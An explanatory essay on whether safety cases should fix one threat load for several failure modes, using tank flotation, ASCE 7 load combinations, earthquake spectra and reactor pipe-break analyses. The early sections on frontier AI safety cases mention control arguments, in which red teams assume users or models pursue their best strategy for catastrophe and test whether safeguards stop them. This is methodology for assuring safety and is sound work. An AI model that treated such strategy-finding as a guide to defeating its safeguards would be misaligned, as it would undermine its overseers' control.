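# Whether safety cases should fix a separate threat load for each failure mode

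## What a threat load is and when one can stand for several

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or release something. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies used to assure safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to study the safety of their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Critics of this method say that an adequate case is very hard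 to write or review and that a poor one gives false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

Every safety case makes assumptions about what the system will have to withstand, such as a weight on a warehouse floor, an accident at a reactor, an armed group at a nuclear site or a hostile prompt to a language model. Structural engineers speak of load cases, reactor engineers of design basis accidents, security planners of design basis threats and AI developers of threat models. "Threat load" covers all of these. Most systems can fail in several ways, and checking every failure mode against one threat load takes less work than working out a separate load for each. This shortcut is sometimes harmless, but it can also hide a failure that the safety case should have caught.

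AI developers now have a practical reason to care about the difference. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that frontier training runs using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) be allowed to continue only with structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

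### Where the threat load enters a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch an example for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. This claim breaks down into several "capability red lines", or limits on what the model can do. Test results and expert reports are the evidence that the model is below each line. The scope sets the context for the safety claim by describing the system and stating the assumptions under which the argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the safety claim to a given context.

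One of those assumptions is a threat load, a buffer that the sketch includes because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. It allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software that people build around a model), and for further training with more than a tenth of the original computation. Once outside progress uses up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The sketch sets one buffer for all the red lines. That may be fine, but better scaffolding could plausibly raise a model's skill at hacking faster than its skill at chemistry, making the same year too short for one red line even if it is ample for another.

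The order in which developers write a safety case encourages this sort of sharing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for AI in which developers first describe the whole system of models, software and people, and the setting in which it will run. They then break the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server or the system developing a weapon of mass destruction. Next they justify assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights or that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will respect the terms of service. Only then do they divide the system into parts and argue that the parts are unlikely to produce an unacceptable outcome, whether alone or acting together.

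The assumptions about the setting are therefore made before the argument about any particular harm starts, and each branch of the argument relies on them. Clymer and colleagues also want the acceptable probability of a harm to fall as the harm grows worse, so a shared assumption has to meet several standards at once. For example, it may be tolerable for one customer in a thousand to break the terms of service if the result is spam, but not if it is a weapon.

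Older industries have more practice at choosing threat loads. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the "design basis" of a nuclear plant as the worst environmental challenges the plant must deal with. The possible events are endless, so engineers choose worst cases that they can justify and that bound the rest, such as the biggest projectile that could hit the reactor building or the largest credible tsunami. Alternatively, they can work with a probability distribution over events. Security planners also choose worst-case attackers to bound the rest. The design basis excludes threats that planners know about but don't consider credible, as well as threats that nobody has thought of.

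Mistakes at this stage can have serious consequences. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft trace back to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and none has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, where the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. If AI resembles aviation in this respect, the choice of threat load deserves at least as much scrutiny as the tests developers run against it.

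Bloomfield and Rushby's examples also show that an event is "worst" only along a particular dimension. A projectile, an earthquake and a flood load a building in different ways, so the largest tsunami cannot stand in for the largest projectile. For AI applications, they think it may be difficult even to list a set of events with adequate coverage. They complain that the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024, appear to assume hostile environments, very hazardous applications and catastrophic consequences without explaining how these were selected. Other studies that start from healthcare or education identify quite different hazards. A minor harm can also become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale, and a scenario built around one malicious expert does not necessarily bound that harm.

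### The condition for reuse

A little notation makes "worst" precise. Let s be a threat load and k a failure mode, and write g_k(s) for the severity of load s with respect to mode k. Depending on the mode, g_k might be a force on a floor, a temperature in a reactor core or the probability that a model gives up dangerous instructions. Each mode has a limit L_k. The safety case has to show that

g_k(s) ≤ L_k, for every load s in scope and every failure mode k.

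Nobody can test every load. In practice an analyst tests one load, s*, and reasons from it to the others. For mode k that step is valid only if

g_k(s*) ≥ g_k(s), for every load s in scope.

A load that meets this condition is a bounding load for mode k. Every other load in scope is at most as severe for that mode, so a system that survives the bounding load survives the others too. One load can serve all the failure modes only if it meets the condition for each of them. Loads are compared only within a single mode, so it does not matter that floors and reactor cores use different units, or that one harm is far worse than another. The load s* can be an invented one that could never really happen, provided that it is severe enough for the mode in question.

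Sometimes a load falls short for one mode by an amount that the analyst can bound. Suppose that no load in scope exceeds s* by more than a margin m_k, so that

g_k(s) ≤ g_k(s*) + m_k, for every load s in scope.

The analyst may then keep s* and check that g_k(s*) + m_k ≤ L_k. But justifying m_k requires knowing roughly how severe the worst load for mode k can get, and finding that out is much of the work that reusing s* was supposed to save. A safety factor of two applied to every mode is a margin in this sense only if somebody has shown that it covers the gap for each one.

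If a load fails the condition, the system may well still withstand everything in scope, but the safety case has not shown that it does. The condition also needs rechecking whenever the list of harms or the scope grows, because a load that bounds four failure modes may be too mild to bound a fifth.

### A tank that floats

Suppose a tank weighs 20 units empty and 120 full. It stands on a floor that can hold 130, and a flood can push it upwards with a force of 50. Either the floor could give way or the tank could float off.

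An engineer who thinks of weight as the danger will take "full tank" as the threat load. The full tank weighs 120 units and the floor holds 130, so the floor check passes. A flood would push the tank up with 50 units of force, so the flotation check passes too, with 70 to spare. But if the flood comes when the tank has been drained for cleaning, the tank weighs only 20 units and floats.

| Tank | Flood | Net downward force | Floor holds (130 or less) | Tank stays put (0 or more) |
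|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Yes | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | No | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | Yes | −30 | Yes | No |

In the notation above, the severity for flotation is uplift minus weight, with a limit of 0. During a flood, the severity is −70 for the full tank and +30 for the empty one. The full tank, which bounds the floor check, is therefore the mildest load for flotation, and the difference of 100 between the two loads exceeds the margin of 70 that the engineer calculated with the full tank. The arithmetic in each check was correct, but the engineer wrongly treated a load that was conservative for a failure mode worsened by weight as conservative for one that weight helps prevent. Analysts of a pipe break in a nuclear reactor face the same conflict between cautious assumptions.

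Repairing one failure mode can again cause the other. Thirty units of ballast would just hold the empty tank down, but the full tank would then weigh 150 and break the floor. Ground anchors would work, since they pull only when the tank starts to rise. So would a rule that staff keep at least 30 units of liquid in the tank whenever a flood is possible. The rule takes the empty tank in a flood out of scope without changing the tank or the floor. It belongs with the deployment assumptions of Clymer and colleagues, so the safety case now needs evidence that staff will follow it.

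The same load can sometimes be used for several failure modes, even for this tank. If the tank stood on legs that could buckle, and we ignored flotation, a greater downward force would bring both the floor and the legs closer to failure. A full tank on dry ground would then be the worst load for both, so it would be enough to check that one load against each limit.

### Three things that "one threat assumption" can mean

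The engineer with the full tank reused one specific load. This is the simplest way to share an assumption, and it is attractive because everyone can picture the load and one test rig or set of test prompts is enough. It is safe if the load bounds every failure mode on the list, or if a justified margin covers the shortfall. Agreeing that the load is "extreme" is not enough, because a full tank is extreme and still does not bound every failure mode.

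An envelope is a composite load that takes the worst value of each component, whether or not those values ever occur together. For example, an analyst might apply the highest weight, the strongest wind and the greatest heat on record at once. If increasing a component never reduces the severity of any failure mode, the envelope is at least as severe as any real load for every mode, because no real load exceeds it in any component. The method requires each component to get worse in the same direction for every failure mode.

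The tank violates that requirement. Combining the highest weight with the highest uplift gives a full tank in a flood, with a net downward force of 70. That is milder for the floor than a full tank on dry ground, and milder for flotation than an empty tank in a flood, so an envelope of maximum values bounds neither failure mode. Two envelopes would work, one with the greatest weight and no uplift, the other with the least weight and the greatest uplift. Even then, the analyst has to rule out components whose worst value lies between the extremes, as when a half-full tank sloshes more than a full one. The builder also pays for strength against combinations that may never arise.

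The remaining possibility is to share a set of loads and search it afresh for each harm. For the tank, the set would contain all four combinations in the table. The worst load for the floor is the full tank on dry ground, and the worst for flotation is the empty tank in a flood. The two searches share only the boundary of the set. When the threat is a person, an attacker budget sets that boundary by limiting the attacker's knowledge, access, time and money, and the attacker may do anything within those limits. A thief and a saboteur with the same equipment would choose different routes through a nuclear site. The "control arguments" that Clymer and colleagues describe, which rest on safeguards around a capable model, have this form. They start from the assumption that some users and models will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and a red team (testers who play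 the attacker) tries to find those strategies and show that the safeguards stop them.

Unlike a shared load, a shared set stays conservative for every failure mode when the attacker's budget is increased, because enlarging the set can never lower the worst severity it contains. If one harm attracts attackers with more resources than another does, the developer can assume the larger budget for every harm, even if some harms then get safeguards they do not need. This works only when the larger budget includes everything in the smaller one. An insider with a door pass and an outsider with a large computing cluster hold different resources, so the common set must include what each can do.

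Someone must also be able to search the set for its worst case. For the tank, a formula gives the worst case. A red team finds only the worst attack it thinks of, which may be milder than the worst that exists, so any error makes the system look safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the users and AI systems it stands in for, though they admit that this could be difficult to justify. Users may together spend more effort on breaking a model than its evaluators did, and an input too rare to appear in testing may still appear in deployment.

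This shortfall can differ between harms even when the attackers' assumed budgets are identical. If a red team assumes the same resources for hackers and chemists but spends nine days testing hacking and one testing chemistry, it has searched properly only for hacking attacks. For scaffolding, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers either argue that further advances will be too small to make the system dangerous, or monitor progress and reassess. Both approaches need evidence for each harm, since a new tool may greatly help a hacker without helping a would-be chemist.

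## Building loads: dead weight, wind and earthquakes in the ASCE 7 standard

Structural engineers in the United States take their loads from ASCE 7, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. It covers dead load (the permanent weight of the building, written D), live load (people and contents, L), wind (W), earthquakes (E), snow, rain and a few others. Engineers check a building against a short list of load combinations, each of which multiplies several loads by fixed factors and adds them up. Lecture notes from Al-Mustaqbal University (2024) give the list for strength design, one of the two methods that ASCE 7 allows. With S for snow, and leaving out some alternatives, it includes:

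- 1.4D
- 1.2D + 1.6L + 0.5S
- 1.2D + 1.0W + 0.5L + 0.5S
- 0.9D + 1.0W
- 0.9D + 1.0E

The last two lines are for wind or earthquake forces that act against the weight, so in practice the engineer subtracts those forces from it. The engineer therefore assumes that the same roof is 20 per cent heavier than its nominal weight in one check and 10 per cent lighter in another. These assumptions don't need to agree, because the conservative choice is a high weight for a beam that might break under it and a low weight for a roof that might blow off.

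For each beam, connection or overturning check, engineers run all the ASCE 7 load combinations, which are not labelled by failure mode, and use the worst one. This is the approach of sharing one set of loads and searching it again for each harm, and the set is small enough to search completely. Gravity combinations with 1.2D usually govern floors and columns, while the combinations with 0.9D govern uplift, overturning and sliding.

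### Why dead weight has two values

The engineers Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell derived the factors in the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), which proposed them for A58, the forerunner of ASCE 7. They began with a list of the ways a structure can fail. The first was loss of equilibrium, in which the structure overturns, lifts off or slides as a rigid body, perhaps without breaking anywhere. Broken members, spreading collapse and very large deformations followed.

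In their data, the average dead load was 1.05 times the nominal value, with errors equally likely in either direction. They chose a dead load factor of 1.2 for cases where other loads add to the weight. The analysis supported a factor of about 1.10, but they doubted that the profession would accept a number that low. For cases where other loads counteract the weight, they set the factor the same distance below the average, at 0.9.

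They also explained why a single safety factor is not enough. Suppose the weight of a tall structure compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind adds 500 on one side and subtracts 500 on the other. One side is then under 900 in compression and the other under 100 in tension. If the material can take 1,800 in compression and 200 in tension, both sides use half their strength, and the design appears to have a safety factor of two everywhere. But a wind load only 20 per cent above the design value raises the tension to its limit of 200, while the compression side would survive 2.8 times the design wind load. The tension is a small difference between two large stresses, so a safety factor on it gives little protection against an error in the wind load. The four engineers noted that others had attributed the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in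 England to this cause.

For convenience, they made some parts of their scheme the same for every failure mode. At the same target reliability, the best live-load factor was 2.10 for a steel beam and 1.61 for one type of reinforced-concrete beam. They fixed the factor at 1.6 for every material because two sets of loads would have confused an office designing a concrete floor on a steel frame. Each material's committee could then adjust the resistance factor, which scales down the strength that a designer may count on.

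That works well on average, but the shared load is not a bounding load. The fitting procedure penalised too much and too little strength equally, so some designs end up slightly below the target. For steel beams, the reliability index (roughly, the number of standard deviations between the average design and failure) ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 in the examples, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under existing practice.

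Uplift got less protection out of this than gravity did. When wind added to the weight, the four engineers aimed at an index of 2.5 and settled on a wind factor of 1.3. For wind that lifts, they aimed at only 2.0, which called for a factor of about 1.25 for steel beams, and they rounded it to 1.3 for consistency. Reaching 2.5 for uplift as well would have taken a factor of 1.5. On a normal distribution, an index of 2.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.6 per cent and an index of 2.0 to about 2.3 per cent, so the same wind factor left uplift with nearly four times the notional risk. They refused to extend the factor to earthquakes, whose forces are far more variable than those of wind, and gave them 1.5. (ASCE 7 has since redefined W and E as rarer, stronger events, which is why both now carry a factor of 1.0.)

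### Solar panels on a flat roof

Many rooftop solar arrays are not bolted to the roof, and concrete blocks hold them down by weight alone. Suppose the panels and blocks weigh 20 pounds per square foot and the design wind pulls up with 30 pounds per square foot.

An engineer may also check this with allowable stress design, the older of the two methods in ASCE 7, which compares more ordinary "service" loads with a reduced strength. The engineer multiplies the wind load W by 0.6 to get a service-level wind. The method's load combinations include both D + 0.6W and 0.6D + 0.6W.

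| Check | Weight counted | Uplift counted | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| D + 0.6W | 20 | 18 | 2 down |
| 0.6D + 0.6W | 12 | 18 | 6 up |
| 0.9D + 1.0W (strength design) | 18 | 30 | 12 up |

The second line, which ASCE 7 also requires, leaves 6 pounds per square foot of uplift for anchors or extra ballast to resist. If the engineer checked only the first line, the array would seem to need no anchors. Under strength design, the array also needs anchors or extra ballast.

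On 11 November 2022 the wind committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California issued a statement, which appears with a commentary in STRUCTURE magazine's *Statement on required load combinations for wind uplift* (2023). The committee had learned that designers of ballasted arrays were ignoring or altering the 0.6D + 0.6W combination, so that D + 0.6W governed uplift. The designers argued that the 0.6 on dead load only allows for uncertainty about the weight, and that since concrete blocks can be weighed, there is no reason to reduce their weight by 40 per cent in the calculation.

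The committee replied that the 0.6 has a different purpose, which is to make allowable stress design give results similar to those of strength design. The arithmetic supports this. Both terms in 0.6D + 0.6W carry the same factor, so the array passes only if D, the ballast, is at least as large as W, the full design wind load. In strength design, the array passes if 0.9D is at least W. Knowing the ballast exactly would justify raising the 0.9 to 1.0 at most, and D would then have to be at least W, which is the same check that the engineers wanted to drop.

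Dropping the 0.6 factor on dead weight means designing for a much weaker wind. An array that only just satisfies D + 0.6W lifts at 60 per cent of the design pressure, or about 77 per cent of the design wind speed, because pressure rises with the square of speed. For ordinary buildings, according to the commentary in STRUCTURE magazine, a wind that strong comes about once in 40 years, while the design wind comes once in 700. The annual chance that the array lifts is therefore about 17 times what it should be, and the chance over a 30-year life is about 50 per cent instead of 4. The commentators were still finding this error in designs after the statement, and they recommended reviewing existing arrays and adding ballast where necessary.

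Adding ballast raises the same difficulty as the tank. The array in the example needs to weigh 30 pounds per square foot instead of 20, and the roof must carry the extra weight. Under 1.2D, the array's share of the load on the beams rises from 24 to 36 pounds per square foot. The commentators warn that some roofs may not have the capacity, in which case the owner has to modify the array, its racking or the roof.

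### The dispute over the 0.6 factor

According to Jaspal Singh Saini, an engineer at Bechtel, writing in STRUCTURE magazine, the 1995 edition of ASCE 7 had a separate stability rule for allowable stress design. The overturning moment from wind could not exceed two-thirds of the dead load's resisting moment, a safety factor of 1.5. The 1998 edition replaced this rule with load combinations that include 0.6D, which give a safety factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The two-thirds rule remains in the model building codes as a separate requirement accompanying an alternative set of combinations, and a 2014 article in STRUCTURE magazine warned engineers not to overlook it. Two-thirds of 20 is about 13, so the array in the example would have failed under that rule too.

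Many engineers disliked the change, which Ellingwood and Yue Li defended in two papers. In *Reliability basis for counteracting load combinations in ASCE standard 7-05*, Ellingwood and Li (2007) argued that the lower factor was needed for consistent reliability between the two design methods. In *Counteracting Structural Loads*, Ellingwood and Li (2009) called the requirement controversial and traced the trouble to the older practice of applying one safety factor to the difference between the two loads. They concluded that leaving the gravity load unreduced may give inadequate safety. The California committee quoted their advice not to raise the factor above 0.6 in these situations.

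Practitioners seem to fall into this misreading easily. An engineer asked the consultancy S. K. Ghosh Associates whether foundations could be exempt from the factor, because their concrete always stays in place and its weight is well known. The firm replied in *Reduction of Dead Load for Foundation Design* (2014) that 0.9D against a strength-level wind and 0.6D against a service-level wind produce substantially the same designs.

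Engineers can also add too much margin. According to Saini, many still apply the traditional safety factor of 1.5 to overturning and sliding on top of the 0.6D or 0.9D combinations, which he considers wasteful because those combinations already contain the margin. The 0.6 factor only makes sense together with the wind level it is paired with, so an engineer who does not know where it came from can easily remove it or count it twice.

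### A spectrum that covers every earthquake

For shaking, a shared envelope works much better. Every building sways at several natural periods. A 42-storey tower may take about four seconds to sway over its whole height, and one second or less for motions in which parts of the tower move in opposite directions. An earthquake shakes the ground at many periods at once, and engineers summarise a recording of it with a response spectrum. For each period, the spectrum gives the peak acceleration of a simple oscillator with that natural period.

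To build a uniform hazard spectrum, an analyst picks a level of rarity, such as a 2 per cent chance in 50 years. For one vibration period, the analyst considers all the nearby faults and finds the acceleration that has this chance of being exceeded, then repeats the calculation for other periods and joins the points into a curve. The curve is an envelope, as defined earlier. Its points are equally rare, but one earthquake is unlikely to reach all of them, so the curve as a whole is rarer.

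The conditional mean spectrum takes one rare value and asks what the rest of the earthquake would probably look like. Baker (2015), in *Ground motion selection for performance-based engineering, and the Conditional Mean Spectrum*, works through an example from southern California:

1. Choose a conditioning period T\*, here 1 second, and read the acceleration at that period from the uniform hazard spectrum.
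2. Find the kind of earthquake most likely to cause such strong shaking at the site. In the example it has magnitude 7 and is 12 kilometres away.
3. Predict the typical spectrum of such an earthquake from past recordings. At 1 second, the target lies 2 standard deviations above the prediction. This number is called ε.
4. For every other period, multiply ε by the correlation between that period and T\*. Between 1 and 2 seconds the correlation is 0.75, so the expected ε at 2 seconds is 1.5.
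5. Turn these values back into accelerations.

As a formula, with μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of acceleration and ρ for the correlation, the spectrum at period T is

ln Sa(T) = μ(T) + ρ(T, T\*) · ε(T\*) · σ(T).

At T\* the correlation is 1 and the two spectra meet, while at other periods the conditional spectrum is lower. If σ were 0.6, going from 2 standard deviations to 1.5 would reduce the acceleration by about a quarter. Engineers then pick real earthquake recordings that fit the chosen spectrum and apply them to a computer model of the building.

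The reduction can save a lot of concrete. *Evaluation of conditional mean spectra code criteria for ground motion selection* (Bassman, Zhong and Baker, 2022) cites a seawall in Seattle whose designers tried both methods. The wall had to be about 40 per cent thicker with the uniform hazard spectrum than with three conditional spectra, at an extra cost of several million dollars.

### One building, three vibration periods

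A conditional spectrum is severe only near its conditioning period, and different kinds of damage depend on different periods. Bassman and colleagues measured the effect on a computer model of a 42-storey concrete building in Los Angeles. They built 17 conditional spectra, with conditioning periods from 0.15 to 9 seconds, and matched 40 recordings to each. For every spectrum they calculated the storey drift (how far one floor moves sideways relative to the next, as a share of the storey's height), the base shear (the horizontal force at the bottom) and the roof acceleration.

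Drift, base shear and roof acceleration each peaked under a different spectrum, so none of the 17 spectra was a bounding load for all three. Drift was greatest with a conditioning period of 5 seconds. The building's longest natural period is 4.22 seconds, but strong shaking softens the structure and lengthens that period by about a fifth, to 5 seconds. Base shear peaked at 1 second and roof acceleration at half a second, close to the building's second and third natural periods.

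The uniform hazard spectrum gave 35 per cent more drift, 16 per cent more base shear and 9 per cent more roof acceleration than the worst conditional spectrum. The margin added by using the envelope therefore varies by failure mode, even within one building.

Few engineering offices would run 17 spectra with 40 recordings each. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7 accepts two spectra in each horizontal direction, with 11 recordings per spectrum, under two conditions. Each spectrum must reach the full code level at its own conditioning period, and the higher of the two must stay above 75 per cent of the code level across a range of periods that depends on the building, here 0.46 to 8.4 seconds. If both spectra fall below 75 per cent anywhere in that range, the engineer has to raise them artificially or add another. Bassman and colleagues tried three pairs that satisfied these rules, again with 40 recordings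 per spectrum.

| Spectra | Storey drift | Base shear (meganewtons) | Roof acceleration (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform hazard | 2.64% | 42.1 | 1.27 |
| Worst of 17 conditional | 1.95% | 36.3 | 1.16 |
| Pair at 1 and 5 seconds | 1.95% | 36.3 | 1.06 |
| Pair at 3 and 8 seconds | 1.87% | 34.3 | 1.00 |
| Pair at 0.15 and 9 seconds | 2.24% | 32.2 | 1.03 |

The pair at 1 and 5 seconds reproduces the worst drift and base shear, since it includes the periods that drive them, but it underestimates roof acceleration by 9 per cent. The badly chosen pair at 0.15 and 9 seconds overestimates drift by 15 per cent and underestimates base shear by 11 per cent, so someone who looked only at drift would think it conservative.

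These shortfalls are modest, about as large as the change from using 11 recordings instead of 40. Bassman and colleagues therefore think an engineer who uses so few recordings gains little from perfecting the choice of periods. They also tested a stricter proposal to set the floor at 90 per cent of the uniform hazard spectrum. With the pair at 1 and 5 seconds, this brought all three results above the worst of the 17, by 5 to 11 per cent. The floor is a smaller envelope that covers failure modes the engineer overlooked when choosing the periods.

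### When a code allows a single conditional spectrum

The draft of the new European earthquake code, Eurocode 8, also introduces conditional spectra, but it fixes the conditioning period at the building's longest natural period. In *Influence of ground motion record selection on higher mode demands*, Poveda and O'Reilly (2025) tested this rule on five concrete shear-wall buildings of 4 to 20 storeys, which they designed under the current code for a site in Düzce, Turkey. They used 22 conditional spectra and one uniform hazard spectrum, with 40 recordings for each at ten levels of rarity, or 9,200 scaled recordings in all.

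Recordings conditioned on the slowest period gave drifts close to those from the uniform hazard spectrum, but they understated base shear. At the code's design level, a return period of 475 years, they produced on average only 62 per cent of the base shear produced by recordings conditioned on the second period, while those conditioned on the third period produced 85 per cent. An engineer who followed the draft and checked only drift would miss this shortfall. Shear forces need particular care in such buildings because these models could not show a wall failing in shear. Poveda and O'Reilly recommend adding at least a second set of recordings, conditioned on the second period.

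By contrast, the choice of spectrum made little difference for bending failure at the base. Spectra with a wide range of conditioning periods made the wall yield, and once it yields, the bending moment can hardly grow any further.

The uniform hazard spectrum also performed well in this study. Across the five buildings, three kinds of demand and two levels of rarity, it gave between 0.98 and 1.12 times the worst result from the conditional spectra. The few values below 1 show that an envelope of shaking isn't strictly a bounding load for a building that yields, although differences of 1 or 2 per cent could easily come from the choice of recordings. The envelope overestimated the worst result by at most 12 per cent, far less than in Los Angeles. Since it requires one set of recordings instead of several, an engineer might reasonably prefer to pay for slightly more concrete and do less analysis.

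An envelope suits earthquake shaking because stronger shaking at any period seldom helps a building. But dead weight helps resist uplift, so ASCE 7 still combines earthquake loads with dead load factored both up (1.2D) and down (0.9D).

### When no single value is conservative

Stiffness is harder to handle than either. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, describes a system in which language-model agents carry out a complete structural analysis from a photograph. The agents have to guess many properties of the part, and Wilke argues that the "conservative" guess depends on the failure mode, the kind of loading and the property. A single conservative set of parameters can be logically impossible, he writes, because different limits may have different worst cases. Under his alternative, "task-dependent conservatism", the analyst finds the worst value in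 the possible range for each limit, and the part passes only if it satisfies every limit at that limit's own worst value.

His structural example compares two kinds of loading. If a fixed force acts on a part, flexible supports increase both stress and deflection, so it is conservative to assume flexible supports. If something forces the part to move a fixed distance, a stiffer part develops larger internal forces, so it is conservative to assume higher stiffness instead.

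Suppose a spring's stiffness is somewhere between 50 and 100 newtons per millimetre. A fixed force of 200 newtons stretches it 4 millimetres at the lowest stiffness and 2 at the highest. Stretching it by a fixed 2 millimetres produces a force of 100 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 200 at the highest. Checking that it doesn't stretch too far under the fixed force therefore requires the low value, and checking that it doesn't break under the fixed stretch requires the high one. The average of 75 would underestimate both the stretch and the force, and adding a margin to the weight or the wind would not correct that.

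Wilke's own demonstration was an easier case, in which agents analysed a steel shelf bracket under a fixed load of 200 newtons, with three assumptions about how firmly the wall holds it. One agent labelled the stiffest support as conservative for strength, reasoning that it would concentrate stress at the bend. In the simulation, the stiffest support gave the lowest peak stress, 799 megapascals, against 1,651 for the nominal support and 2,024 for the flexible one. These peaks occur where the model fixes the bracket to the wall and are partly a numerical artefact, so the agents did not use them in the design check. Still, their order agrees with Wilke's rule for fixed forces and contradicts the agent's label.

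Moving the whole load to the tip of the bracket had a larger effect than changing the supports. Of the seven runs, it produced both the highest peak stress and the largest deflection, so one load governed both limits in this case. The agents could tell only because they had compared the variants on each limit. If they had relied on the label they assigned beforehand, they would have checked strength with the mildest support.

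## A reactor pipe break: assumptions that point in opposite directions

In a pressurized water reactor, water circulates through the core under enough pressure to stay liquid. If a large pipe breaks, the water bursts out as steam and hot spray into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can fail if it stays dry. Meanwhile, the steam raises the pressure in the containment and could make it leak or burst. The containment is the final barrier against a release of radioactive material.

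High containment pressure strains the building but helps cool the fuel, just as dead weight strains a beam but holds down a roof. A cautious analyst therefore has to assume high pressure when checking the building and low pressure when checking the fuel.

### How pressure helps to cool the fuel

A large break empties the reactor vessel in well under a minute, and the emergency core cooling system then refills it from the bottom. When the water reaches the hot fuel rods, much of it boils. The steam has to escape through the pipework to the break, and until it does, it holds back the incoming water, an effect engineers call steam binding.

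Steam binding gets worse at low pressure because the steam takes up more room. A pound of steam fills about 13.7 cubic feet at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) and 20.1 cubic feet at 20 psi, counting from vacuum, so that the atmosphere is 14.7. The bulkier steam has to move faster through the same pipes, which increases friction. As a rough guide, suppose that the water outside the core pushes with a fixed pressure Δp. The mass flow of steam G and its volume per pound v are then related by

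Δp = c · G² · v,

where c depends on the pipework. G is proportional to 1/√v, so a fall from 30 to 20 psi reduces the flow of steam out of the core by about 17 per cent, and the water rises more slowly.

In *The Effect of Low Pressurized Water Reactor Containment Pressure on Peak Cladding*, Manno (1980) calculated how containment pressures of 20, 22.5, 25 and 30 psi would affect the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, in a typical reactor with four cooling loops. The cladding became significantly hotter at the lower pressures. US regulations limit its peak temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). According to Manno, this limit often determines how much power the hottest part of the core may produce.

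### Two analyses of the same accident

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check licence applications against its Standard Review Plan. The instructions for the low-pressure analysis are in *Minimum Containment Pressure Analysis for Emergency Core Cooling System Performance Capability Studies* (November 1975), which is section 6.2.1.5 of the plan. In it, the NRC warned that the two analyses apply their safety margins in opposite directions. The low-pressure analysis is not conservative for the peak pressure in the building, and it "cannot be used to determine the containment design basis".

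| Input | Checking the fuel | Checking the building |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pressure | Lowest in normal operation | Highest |
| Initial temperature | Lowest | Highest |
| Initial humidity | Highest | Lowest |
| Free volume for the steam | Largest estimate | Smallest estimate |
| Sprays and fan coolers | All at full capacity, with the coldest water | Weakened by the worst single failure |
| Heat transfer to walls and equipment | Overestimated | Underestimated |

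The middle column follows the NRC's instructions. For the building, Westinghouse's (1995) safety report on the AP600 reactor assumed the maximum initial pressure and minimum heat removal, and the NRC asks analysts to assume whichever single equipment failure gives the highest pressure. The remaining entries in the last column follow from the NRC's statement that the margins are opposite.

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last reviewed in March 2021, lists Revision 3, from March 2007, as the current version of section 6.2.1.5. The instructions for the calculation are now in a separate document, Branch Technical Position 6-2. The NRC's *Containment Functional Design* (2007) still treats the two analyses separately. The building has to withstand the accident's pressure, while the pressure analysts use to judge core cooling must not exceed "a conservatively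 low value".

The assumptions differ most on heat transfer, because steam that condenses on a cold surface no longer adds to the pressure. To check the fuel, the NRC told analysts to assume a peak condensation rate four times the rate given by a standard formula. They also had to count every cold surface in the building, including ladders and cable trays. Leaving out the ladders is cautious when checking the building, so Bordelon, Massie and Zordan (1974), in *Westinghouse Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Model*, instructed plant owners to include any surfaces that the building analysis had neglected. They also needed a figure for how easily heat passes from the steel lining into the concrete behind it. They believed that the true value lay between 10 and 100, in the units they used, but assumed 300 until better data arrived.

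Bordelon and colleagues plotted both analyses for a typical plant on one chart. For the same break, a complete rupture of a pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor, the pressure curve is high in the building analysis and low in the fuel analysis. Both curves are deliberately unrealistic, so neither predicts what would happen.

Low pressure inside the building can also damage it. If sprays cooled the air too much, for example, the atmosphere would press the walls inwards. The NRC's *PWR Dry Containments, Including Subatmospheric Containments* lists the greatest external pressure on the containment as a separate item for review. Assuming high internal pressure is cautious when checking whether the building could burst, but not when checking whether it could buckle.

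### Conflicts within a single check

Choosing a direction for each input can be difficult even with only one failure mode. Reactor analysts must normally assume that one piece of safety equipment fails in addition to the original accident. For core cooling, they customarily chose an emergency diesel generator, because losing it stops some of the pumps that supply water. But losing the generator also stops some of the sprays and fans, which keeps the containment pressure up and helps reflood the core.

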